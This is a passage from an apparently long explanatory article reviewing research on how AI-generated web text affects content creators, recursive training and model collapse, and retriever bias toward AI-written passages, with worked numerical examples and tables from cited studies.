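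Precision would have a limit even if nobody used AI, because averaging a thousand guides that all name the same wrong pier doesn't reveal the right one. Reliance on AI lowers that limit. In the paper's formula, if the shared error has a variance of 1 and conventional creators carry it in full, the limit is 1 with no reliance on AI and about 0.62 with a reliance coefficient of 1.

In the first half of the paper, the company knows how original each creator is and sets individual rates, but in the second half it can't tell creators apart and pays them all the same. Dai and colleagues concede that a company able to set rates by type could keep paying original creators enough to stay. The long-run result therefore depends on AI companies being unable to recognize original work, as well as on their needing a constant supply of it.

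### Borrowing quality through AI tools

Creators use AI too, and the tools can carry quality from one creator's work into another's. In Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), *Content Creation with Spillovers*, everyone's effort can improve everyone else's pages. One of the paper's examples sets the quality of a page at

own effort × (own skill + weighted sum of the others' efforts).

In an illustrative example, two creators each have a skill of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5. Each receives a fixed half of the value of her own page, and effort *x* costs her *x*²/2. Each one's best effort is then 0.25 plus a quarter of the other's, so both settle at one third. If one stops writing, the other's effort drops to 0.25. This is the feedback sum from the first section, with a loop strength of 0.25. It shows how one author's loss of readers could reduce the effort of another who lost none.

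When creators compete, one whose work improves a rival's page may lose her own place as a result. Ohayon and colleagues showed that two common contests, one that gives all the attention to the best page and one that divides it in proportion to quality, can fail to have a stable outcome in pure strategies, where nobody randomizes. Their solution is to fix each creator's maximum share of attention in advance and scale it by the quality of her own page. A rival's improvement then doesn't reduce her share, and a stable outcome always exists. Choosing the maximum shares that produce the most total quality is computationally hard in general, though they found good approximations for some cases.

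These results all assume that other people's effort never lowers the return on one's own and may raise it. That fits a skilled writer who uses AI for background research and then adds reporting, but not the person who turned out 200 island guides in an afternoon, for whom other people's work replaces effort. In both of the paper's worked examples, a creator who makes no effort produces a page of zero quality, so such a person could not profit. If rewriting is the more common use of AI, good work by one author makes effort less worthwhile for the others, which is the opposite of what the model assumes. The AI in this model also doesn't answer readers directly, so it never reduces the attention available to creators as a group.

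### Writing for the readers who stay

Losing readers may change what a page covers as well as the work that goes into it. In Liu and Zhu's model, each producer has a fixed capacity to inform and divides it between two kinds of information. One kind is useful to everyone, such as whether a new food product is safe. The other matters to a particular audience, such as how well the product suits a sustainable lifestyle, and need not be slanted or less accurate. Each reader chooses one source, either a producer who charges or a free AI that recovers the truth with a known probability, called its reliability.

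As the AI becomes more reliable, the market goes through three phases. At first the AI makes no difference. Next, producers cut prices for their best-matched readers, who had been paying the most, but no readers leave. Finally, readers who don't closely match any producer switch to the AI. Producers had been covering broadly useful information partly to attract those readers, so after losing them, producers give more space to the interests of their core audience. Liu and Zhu call this shift polarization, although producers don't move to more extreme positions.

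The size of the shift is worth calculating. With three producers, and readers who give equal weight to both kinds of information, the paper's equations give the following:

| AI reliability | Readers who stay with producers | Capacity spent on broadly useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 54% | 100% | 59% |
| 60% | 78% | 56% |
| 70% | 19% | 50% |

In the last row, the AI takes four fifths of the readers, but the mix of information changes by only nine percentage points. The mix can never fall below 50% in this example because that is what a perfectly matched reader would choose. The loss of readers looks like the bigger problem.

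The model can't be used to study that problem further because Liu and Zhu hold both the number of producers and their total capacity fixed, so producers can't respond to a smaller audience by writing less or closing down. Readers' payments influence what producers cover, but not whether they can afford to cover it.

The AI in Liu and Zhu's main model doesn't depend on producers either, but in an extension it becomes more reliable when producers supply more broadly useful information. Producers then have a reason to withhold that information, because it strengthens a competitor, and they may do so even before any reader has left. Each producer's influence on the AI shrinks as the number of producers grows. Three specialist publishers that supply nearly everything known about a subject might gain by withholding some of it, but an author whose page is one of thousands would barely affect the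 AI by withholding information, and would only make her own page less useful.

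## Training on AI-generated text: theory and experiments

Crawlers can copy AI-generated web pages into the training data of later models. This may lead to model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) divide into two stages in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles that data and usually varies much less. Early collapse is the more realistic worry for the web, and it is harder to notice because most tests of a model cover common things.

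### Collapse with a bell curve

The simplest example uses numbers instead of text. The original data come from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is defined by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The first "model" is a bell curve fitted to *n* of these numbers. Each later model is fitted only to *n* new numbers drawn from the previous model's curve.

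Maximum likelihood, a standard fitting method, picks the settings that make the sample most probable. For the variance, this means averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. Those distances are smaller on average than the distances from the true mean, so the estimate tends to come out slightly too low:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

With *n* = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, so 100 generations keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The mean also drifts, because each fit adds new error to the error from previous fits. After 100 generations, the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

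Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias in each variance estimate, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average variance over many runs stays at its original level only because a few runs have a very large variance. For *n* = 100, the median run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations.

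Larger samples slow the process down. With a million numbers per generation, 100 generations reduce the expected variance by only about 0.01%. Training sets for language models are enormous, but whether a rare subject survives depends on the number of documents about that subject. Suppose three documents in a huge collection describe one small island, and each generation draws a new collection of the same size at random from the previous one, so that a subject cannot return once it is lost. The chance that the island is missing from the next generation is about 5%, and the chance that it disappears within ten generations is about 60%. These figures are the same for a collection of a million documents and one of a trillion.

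A language model doesn't copy its training documents in fixed proportions, so real losses could be faster or slower than this.

### Shumailov and colleagues' experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on language by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of text from Wikipedia. They then split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations.

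Models were scored by their perplexity on real text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real collection reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. It rose again by 20 to 28 points when later generations got no real text, but only slightly when each generation also got a random 10% of the original data. The output of later models became less varied, as more of it was text to which the first model assigned high probability. It also contained more errors, in text that the first model would almost never have produced.

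The paper appeared in *Nature* in July 2024 and did much to spread the fear that AI text would ruin future models. Its main experiment now looks like a worst case. OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, and the experiment generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so reduces variety by itself. The version with no real text is also realistic only if developers discard the human text they already have, which they have no reason to do.

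### Replacing old data or keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training each generation of a model only on the previous generation's output (*replace*) with training it on the original data plus everything generated since (*accumulate*).

They worked out the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from real data with some random noise. Each later generation takes the previous model's predictions, adds new noise and uses the result as data. Under replace, every generation adds a full helping of error, so after *n* generations the test error is *n* times that of the first model. Under accumulate, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the model by 1/*i* as much, and because the test error is a squared distance,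 it contributes 1/*i*². The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The table gives each model's test error as a multiple of the first model's. The third column shows an intermediate case, in which developers discard old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time. The last column, calculated for comparison, assumes that every new batch is real data.

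| Generations | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate | Accumulate real data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 | about 0.01 |

Keeping old data stops the error from growing out of control. But as the last column shows, 99 batches of AI-generated data still leave the model somewhat worse than it was at the start, while 99 batches of real data would have cut its error to about a hundredth of its starting value.

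The bell curve behaves the same way. If the data accumulate, the *k*-th fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(*nk*²) instead of 1 − 1/*n*, so each generation removes less variance than the one before. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues derived the limit in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024). For *n* = 100, about 98% of the expected variance remains, however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The "real" data in this experiment were therefore AI-generated too. Over five generations, the error on test stories rose under replace and stayed level or fell under accumulate. Models of molecules showed the same contrast. In a model of faces, error rose slowly even under accumulate, and the generated faces kept major features but seemed to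 lose details such as glasses, which resembles early collapse.

Under full accumulation, every generation needs a longer and more expensive training run. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a regime in which all data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Error rose more than under full accumulation, but it usually leveled off. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider this regime the closest to real practice. They base this on what developers disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models, though developers have disclosed much less since 2023.

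Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B on different mixtures of human and AI-generated examples. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 AI-generated ones improved the model. With more than 1,024 human examples, adding AI-generated ones almost always made it worse, and removing them could help more than doubling the number of human examples.

### When more data stops helping

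Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, concluded that even 1% of synthetic data in a training set can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger and larger training sets no longer improve the model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, but they use "collapse" to mean that error grows without limit over the generations.

Their result is also for linear regression. Suppose that a share *p* of the training data comes from a source whose answers differ systematically from the truth. A model fitted to the mixture ends up a fraction *p* of the way from the truth toward that source. More data average out the random noise, but they don't move this resting point. With unlimited data, the remaining test error is about

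*p*² × *D*,

where *D* is the error of a model trained only on the synthetic source. If *p* is 50%, a quarter of *D* remains. At 10% it is a hundredth, and at 1% it is a ten-thousandth. *Context Collapse* (2026) quotes the paper's figure as 0.1%, not 1%, but the choice hardly matters because the theory has no safe share above zero. The alarming part of the claim is true in the sense that the floor exists, but at 1% the floor is very low.

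So the two results don't contradict each other. Accumulation in the table above already shows data that no longer help. The papers make different assumptions about the mistakes in AI-generated data. In Gerstgrasser's regression, each batch adds new random noise, while in Dohmatob's, all the synthetic data are wrong in the same direction. The 200 island guides that repeat last year's ferry times fit Dohmatob's assumption better.

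Dohmatob and colleagues also found that synthetic data that differ a lot from real data generally do more damage to larger models. Once a model has more parameters than there are training examples, making it larger can reduce the damage, but some remains. Experiments with GPT-2 models on simple stories supported the theory. It is less clear how far the theory applies to large language models, because a linear model has to average its sources, whereas a language model might learn that some kinds of page are unreliable.

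### A single data point from outside

In the preprint *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. They prove that a model refitted by maximum likelihood only to its own output always collapses. They also find that adding one data point from an outside source could be enough to prevent collapse, even if the model's own output is unlimited. The paper was published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026 and attracted attention for this second result.

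To prevent collapse, the outside data point has to arrive in every round of retraining; adding one human document once is not enough. "Preventing collapse" here means only that the model never gets permanently stuck, not that it stays accurate.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one setting, the chance of heads, and that the real coin is fair. Each round, the model trains on a very large number of its own tosses and one toss of the real coin. The paper's formula then implies that, in the long run, the model's chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. It never settles at "always heads", but it is no better than a random guess. With 100 real tosses per round, it stays between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. The result depends on the number of real tosses, not on whether the model adds a million of its own or a billion.

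The model does much worse on rare events. Suppose heads comes up on only 1% of real tosses and the model gets one real toss per round. By the same formula, the model's estimate of the chance of heads would be below 1 in 10,000 about 85% of the time. In the island guide example, a small supply of human text could likewise prevent total collapse but still leave the island missing from most generations of the model.

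The King's College London press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) states that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases", but Jangjoo and colleagues write that the effect depends on the model and on the source of the outside data. They add that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analyzed. They also found that a prior, a built-in preference for some settings over others, can replace outside data in some models, though in one of their examples only outside data prevent collapse.

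### What selection by attention adds

In all of these models, each generation trains on a random sample of the previous one's output. Text on the web is not a random sample, because people publish the drafts they like, ranking systems show some pages more than others, and authors imitate what succeeds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) adds this kind of selection to recursive training. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The user picks a favorite to enlarge, and only the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset.

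In the paper's model, users choose among several candidates. An item *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), and its chance of being chosen is proportional to e^*r*(*x*). If there are many candidates and the next model learns exactly what users chose, each round changes the model's output according to

new *p*(*x*) = old *p*(*x*) × e^*r*(*x*) / (average of e^*r* over the old output).

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model produces *x*. Each round of selection multiplies the odds, so small advantages compound. If two writing styles start out equally likely and e^*r* is 1.5 times as large for the first, the first style's share is 60% after one round. After five rounds, its odds are 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1, so its share is about 88%. After ten rounds, its share is 98%.

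The formula is exact only for an unlimited number of candidates. With four candidates, as in Midjourney, the first style would reach about 82% after five rounds, and with two it would reach about 74%. The final result is the same in each case. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model trained only on selected output ends up producing only the items with the highest reward.

Including human texts in each round's training data keeps the first style from taking over, but a small share of them limits its spread only weakly. Suppose that half of the data are human texts split equally between the two styles, and the other half are selected output. The first style then settles at about 59%. If human texts make up only a tenth of the data, it settles at about 87%.

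Selection can help or harm, depending on whether attention goes to accurate pages. If users reward guides with the correct ferry times, then under the same formula, correct times spread. Confident prose spreads just as well if users reward it or an answer engine ranks it higher. The earlier links in the feedback loop affect where attention goes, so they matter for training too.

Two later papers show how this can go wrong. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeats the experiment with small pictures. Under ordinary selection, the model generated more and more airplanes, the most preferred of ten subjects. When an attacker manipulated the selection, adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the users' preferences change along with the model, much as the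 users of Jiang and colleagues' recommender grew more interested in whatever they clicked on. Users could then be more satisfied with each generation of the model partly because they have got used to it.

### Experiments on larger models

Most experiments so far used models far smaller than those behind answer engines. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2 models as large as 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them. The models generated text with no prompt, from three tokens of the original training data, or from 64 tokens of it.

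Scores fell slightly in every version. After three rounds, the average over six benchmarks had dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. In a control test, the models trained instead on a billion tokens from a curated human-and-web training mix. The smaller model improved to 60.6 and the larger one stayed at 65.3, so extra training by itself did not cause the drop.

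Filtering didn't solve the problem. The researchers used the smaller model to generate three times as much text as they needed, sorted it by how predictable it was to the model, and trained on one third at a time. Training on the best third left the average unchanged at 59.9. Differences in variety between the synthetic datasets did not explain the losses. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's own unselected text contains nothing that would improve it, and that successful "self-improvement" depends on information that people build into the process.

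The experiment covers only three rounds, and the models never went back to their original data. This makes it closer to replacing data than to accumulating it, although what the models had already learned gave them a strong start.

Training data from the web also includes text generated by other companies' models. Vu and colleagues tested the effect of this by fine-tuning one small language model on science questions and another on school mathematics. In each round, they trained each model on a mixture of its original data and text generated by both models. After 15 rounds with equal parts original and generated data, the models based on Llama 3.2 1B were almost as good at their own subject as before and had improved at the other subject. The science model's error on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4.

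This was possible because each model's output contained information from human data that the other had not been trained on. When the models trained on generated text alone, the mathematics model's error on its own subject rose from 1.2 to 1.9. The exchange also made the models more alike. With the equal mixture, the similarity between their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 means identical. The benefit should shrink as models come to share sources, while the loss of variety remains.

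### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately, despite concerns about collapse. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares several kinds of this text in large-scale training. One round of training on synthetic data did not necessarily make a model worse. Most of the benefits came from mixing ordinary web pages with rephrased text, which a model produces by rewriting existing pages. Textbook-style text often made results worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text.

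A likely reason for the difference is that a rephrased page starts from something a person wrote, so the facts can survive even if the style changes. If a developer rephrases the island author's guide, the new version should still name the right pier. But a textbook passage written from a short prompt can contain only what the model learned in training, plus its mistakes.

Deliberate synthetic data also differ from AI-generated pages that arrive in a crawl. A developer who adds synthetic data deliberately knows which texts a model wrote, chooses how many to include, can test the result, and still has the originals. A developer whose crawl picks up the 200 unchecked guides has none of these advantages. The success of deliberate mixtures shows that AI authorship alone doesn't spoil text for training, but it is weak evidence that unlabeled AI text from the web is harmless.

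### What stands between the web and a model

Unlabeled pages must still pass a developer's filters, such as those for Olmo 3. Kazdan and colleagues point out that their experiments are pessimistic because they ignore this filtering. Each of the main filters stops some AI-generated text, though developers designed most of them for other purposes.

*Deduplication* works well when a site publishes the same generated article under many addresses, but not when a model has written the same guide in 200 different wordings. It can even raise the share of such rewrites in the training data, because it removes exact copies of human pages but leaves the rewrites in.

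*Quality filters* catch spam, broken text and repetition, which were signs of machine-made pages before language models. Fluent AI text has few of these defects. A classifier trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of good writing, like the one for Olmo 3, may score AI text higher than human text.

A *date cut-off* is the only one of the three methods that excludes almost all modern AI-generated text without requiring developers to identify it. Web archives from before late 2022 contain very little of it, and developers can keep using them indefinitely. This makes the "accumulate" scenario, in which older data stays in the training set, realistic. But old archives don't contain new ferry times, laws or research, so a developer who wants current knowledge has to include newer pages, which may be AI-generated.

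Even imperfect detectors of AI text could help with those pages. Suppose that 30% of new pages are AI-generated, and that a detector removes 80% of these and wrongly removes 5% of the human pages. The AI-generated share falls to about 8%, which would lower the error floor in Dohmatob's formula by a factor of 13. But the wrongly removed pages may not be random. If a detector tends to mistake one group's writing for AI text, developers would delete some of the rare human material that early collapse threatens.

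### Do newer crawls train worse models?

Experiments with a known amount of synthetic data can't show how much the real web harms models trained on it. A more direct approach is to train the same model on web archives from different years. Hugging Face did this with Common Crawl archives for FineWeb, an open training dataset it released in 2024. The company trained two small models on the same amount of text from each of nearly a hundred archives and compared their benchmark scores.

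Words and phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", became much more common in the archives from 2023 onward, but models trained on those archives did not do noticeably worse. FineWeb's developers concluded only that AI-generated text did not seem to cause drastic harm.

That is reassuring about the first year or so after ChatGPT, but it does not rule out smaller effects. Scores had already varied considerably between older archives, which cover different sites, and this variation could hide a small loss. The comparison ended with archives from early 2024 and tested only one generation of training. Its benchmarks measured general knowledge and reasoning, not facts found on only a few pages.

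Researchers could run a sharper test by training two models on a single recent crawl, one on the crawl as it is and the other on a version that replaces suspected AI-generated pages with human-written pages on the same subjects. Changes in the sites that Common Crawl visits could not explain any difference between the two models. It would be hard to find enough human-written pages and to be sure that people wrote them.

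### What the progress of frontier models shows

The most advanced models have improved greatly since 2023, even as AI-generated text has spread across the web. This is strong evidence against the prediction that AI text would soon make new models worse than old ones. The methods developers actually use have so far been good enough to prevent that, and Kazdan and colleagues' judgment that a general collapse is unlikely looks sound.

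The same progress is much weaker evidence on whether AI-generated pages do any harm. Over these years, developers also used more computing power, better training methods, more carefully chosen data and extra training on problems with checkable answers. Any of these could have outweighed a loss from AI-generated web text. Measuring any such loss would require knowing how good the same models would have been with cleaner data.

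Headline scores are also a poor test for early collapse. A model can get much better at programming while becoming less accurate on obscure facts, such as which pier a small island's ferry uses, and an answer engine with retrieval can hide this loss by looking the facts up. A suitable test would question successive models of similar size, with search switched off, on thousands of obscure facts that have not changed since before 2022. If early collapse were under way, accuracy on these facts would fall relative to accuracy on well-known ones.

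## Laboratory tests of how rankers treat AI-generated text

Source bias is a ranker's tendency to place AI-generated text above human-written text with the same meaning. The meaning must be the same because an AI-generated page can also rank higher by being more useful, which would not be a bias.

### One passage in two versions

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, named the effect and designed the test that later studies build on. They started with 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, rewrote each one from the prompt "rewrite the following text". The prompt did not include the search queries, so the model could not tailor its rewrites to them. The researchers then put both versions in one collection to be ranked together, and counted a rewrite as relevant whenever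 its original was.

To check whether the two versions had the same meaning, judges compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They found the versions equally relevant in all of the scientific pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, so the check is not fully independent.

The rankers were of three types. BM25, a standard method since the 1990s, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Neural retrievers such as ANCE turn the query and the passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how well the two match. A re-ranker such as monoT5 reorders the best results from an earlier stage. For the scientific abstracts, the first result was a relevant passage of each kind this often:

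| Ranker | Human version first | AI version first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B (neural retriever) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever (neural retriever) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5, reordering BM25's results | 19.7% | 39.7% |

For the remaining queries, the first result was irrelevant. BM25 favored the human versions, while every neural ranker favored the rewrites. With rewrites by ChatGPT, the results were similar for the neural rankers, but BM25 put the human and rewritten versions first equally often.

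Counting only first places exaggerates the difference, because two versions with almost the same score can't both rank first. ANCE's gap for first place is 47% of the average of its two scores. On a measure that gives credit for all of the top five places, the gap is 14%. The smaller figure is more relevant to an answer engine, which usually passes several pages to its model.

### What rankers learn from relevance labels

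Dai and colleagues suspected that neural retrievers favor AI-generated text because they are similar in design to the models that write it. In *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Wang, Dai and colleagues proposed that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, meaning it is easy to predict. Two studies from 2026 instead trace most of the bias to the retrievers' training examples.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 sets of passages, each with human-written and AI-generated versions. They measured how the top five places were split between the two versions, giving higher places more weight. Five of the retrievers had been trained mainly on queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. These five favored AI-generated text in all 70 comparisons, and 61 of the differences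 were statistically significant. The other eight did not share a preference. One of them, SimCSE, was trained without relevance labels and favored human text on 13 of the 14 sets.

The researchers then fine-tuned three retrievers that had been trained without labels, using MS MARCO, a large collection of web search queries with labeled passages that many developers use for training. On MS MARCO passages, the share of top places held by human-written text fell from 69% to 47% for SimCSE and from 64% to 51% for Contriever.

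Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found a similar reversal with Dai and colleagues' pairs. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever ranked the human version first more often, by 20% on scientific abstracts and 18% on Wikipedia passages. Afterward it favored the LLM rewrites by 26% and 23%.

However, fine-tuning on MS MARCO often weakened the preference in retrievers that already strongly favored AI-generated text. For E5, the gap in favor of rewritten scientific abstracts shrank from 117% to 38%. In Huang and colleagues' results, Contriever's AI share on one set of passages fell from 64% to about 50%. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers toward a mild preference for AI-generated text, whether their initial preference was stronger or weaker.

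Xion and Nejdl also trained four retrievers on human passages and, separately, on AI rewrites of the same passages. Contriever favored human text by 96% after training on human Wikipedia passages, and AI-generated text by 50% after training on the rewrites. In all eight comparisons (four retrievers on two collections), retrievers trained on the rewrites ranked AI-generated text more favorably than those trained on the originals. The feedback loop could therefore also operate through rankers, if AI-generated pages enter their training data as well as that of language models.

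### How human labels can favor AI text

A retriever learns by comparing passages that people marked as relevant with other passages, called negatives. Ideally it would learn only which passage answers which query. But the score it learns is roughly

score = match in meaning + log(share of marked passages with this style / share of negatives with it).

Suppose a smooth, explanatory style is twice as common among the marked passages as among the negatives. Every passage in that style then gets a bonus of log 2, whatever the query. If AI-generated text usually has that style, it usually gets the bonus too.

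Huang and colleagues found that MS MARCO passages marked as relevant had lower perplexity than the rest and used slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differed from human text in the same two ways. In the retrievers' embeddings, the average shift from a human passage to its AI rewrite also pointed partly in the same direction as the shift from a passage not marked as relevant to one that was.

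Perplexity alone explains very little of the variation in retrievers' scores. Across 57.6 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between the two was never stronger than −0.033, or about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl checked whether a retriever gave the higher score to whichever version was more predictable to it. This happened about half the time, the rate expected by chance, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on scientific abstracts. Low perplexity is therefore an incomplete explanation of source bias at best. Huang and colleagues treat perplexity as one sign of a broader difference in style, and they call relevance labels a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause.

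Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, present evidence that retrievers can learn to prefer some documents regardless of the query, though they did not test AI-generated text. In a small experiment, they added the tag "[X]" to 90% of relevant training documents and 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on this data had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the tag. Even without added tags, three strong existing retrievers favored complete, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics over niche, fragmentary or highly technical pages, regardless of the query.

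A ranker could for this reason place the island author's notes on paths and ferry times below an encyclopedia-style page, even if a person wrote both. Her disadvantage would come from her style, and somebody else can easily use a language model to write in the style the ranker favors.

### Reducing the bias

If the bonus comes from a difference in style between marked passages and negatives, using negatives with the same style should remove it. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking all the negatives from passages that people had marked as relevant to other queries, which brings the ratio in the formula close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0. The AI share of the top places averaged 51%, compared with 55% under the standard method. Ranking also became less accurate, because these negatives are usually easy to tell from the right answer and the retriever learns less from them.

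Another correction needs no retraining. The researchers averaged the step from human passage to AI rewrite over 1,100 pairs, which gave a direction *n* of length 1. They then removed that direction from every passage embedding *v*:

new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *n*) *n*.

The pairs always came from datasets other than the one being tested. For ANCE, the correction removed about 90% of the average bias on five datasets. For four other retrievers, it removed between a third and about half. It also reduced the bias in 23 of 25 tests with rewrites from a newer model, Qwen3-32B, although the direction came from Llama 2's rewrites. A search company could apply the correction to an existing index cheaply. But it would have to keep checking the direction, which could change as AI writing changes, or sooner if authors adapt to the ranker.

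### Word matching when AI writes the query

BM25's preference for human text depends on who writes the query, so it may not be a reliable safeguard. In an earlier study by much of the same team, *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested BM25 and three similar methods on eight datasets, using both human queries and versions reworded by GPT-4.

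The human passages ranked higher in all 32 combinations of method and dataset when humans wrote the queries. When GPT-4 wrote them, that advantage shrank in every combination and reversed in 16. This happened because these methods rank passages higher when their wording resembles the query's. The difference in resemblance correlated with the rankers' preference at between 0.93 and 0.96.

With query fan-out, a language model writes many of the queries, so an answer engine that uses word matching could lose much of BM25's tendency to rank human text higher. The experiment used reworded versions of existing human queries, so the effect may differ for queries that a model writes from scratch.

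### Filling search results with AI pages

Source bias concerns a single ranking, while simulations can follow what happens as AI-generated pages build up. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one. Five language models answered sets of 200 questions, and their answers were added to the collection from which the next round retrieved its material. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. By then the models had added about 50 texts per question, enough to fill the list, which makes the result less surprising.

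The share of correct answers stayed steady overall, but for questions the models got wrong, documents with the right answer dropped in the rankings, which made the mistakes harder to correct. On two of the question sets, the chance of finding a correct answer among the top five results fell by about a fifth between the first and last rounds.

For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), Yu, Kim and Kim, of the South Korean search company Naver, took 1,000 MS MARCO queries and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write 20 more pages per query, each combining a random selection of the ten originals. They instructed the model to act as a search-optimization specialist and include distinctive keywords from those originals.

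In each of 20 rounds, one of these pages joined the ten originals. Either BM25 or GPT-5-nano chose the top ten, and GPT-5-nano answered the query from them. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared the answers with MS MARCO's reference answers. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for BM25 first, then the result for the language-model ranker.

| AI pages added | AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten | AI share of cited pages | Correct answers |
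|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 68.2% / 68.4% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% / 45% | 56% / 53% | 69.5% / 70.2% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% / 76% | 77% / 79% | 69.1% / 70.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% / 80% | 87% / 82% | 67.7% / 70.2% |

Most of the final 80% reflects the number of AI pages, since a random choice would already give 67%. The AI pages were also somewhat better. They contained the correct answer 67% of the time and the originals only 52%, probably because each AI page drew on several originals. A random choice among correct pages would give roughly 72%. The remaining eight points or so could come from the keywords, source bias, or GPT-5-nano ranking pages it had written itself. The last explanation can't account for BM25's result, which was just as high.

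The starting value of 0% is also uncertain, because Yu and colleagues did not check that people had written the original pages. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified about 16% of the sources cited by answer engines as AI-generated, so some of the original pages may also have been AI-generated.

### Misleading pages

In a second scenario, GPT-5-nano wrote the added pages without using the originals. It wrote an attention-grabbing draft and then replaced facts in it with plausible but wrong ones. These pages always made up less than 0.1% of the language-model ranker's top ten, but 14% of BM25's after five rounds, 24% after ten and 19% after 20. The model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them, but with BM25 the share of correct answers still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

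The experiment doesn't establish that a language model can distinguish true pages from false ones. GPT-5-mini rated 38% of the "misleading" pages correct despite the changes, and the ranker excluded those as well. In the first scenario, a third of the AI pages lacked the correct answer, yet AI pages took most of the top ten. The two sets differed in keywords and in their use of the originals as well as in accuracy. A harder test would use pages that copy the originals closely and change only one important fact. The 200 island guides with last year's ferry times are much more like such pages than like clickbait.

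### What "collapse" means here

Yu and colleagues call the first scenario a collapse because fewer of the retrieved pages came from independent sources, although accuracy held. Eight AI pages about one query are not independent, since all of them rest on the same ten originals and whatever GPT-5-nano had learned in training. The researchers inferred this loss of diversity from the share of AI pages and did not measure how varied the pages or answers were.

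*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) directly measured the variety of models' answers under retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technique of answering from retrieved documents. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, asked models open-ended questions, such as which video games are the best of all time, ten times per round. They then had the model expand one or more of its answers into articles and added those articles to its sources for the next round. For questions that compare products, people or places, they counted a collapse when all ten answers named the same ones. For other questions, they counted a collapse when every pair of answers they checked were paraphrases.

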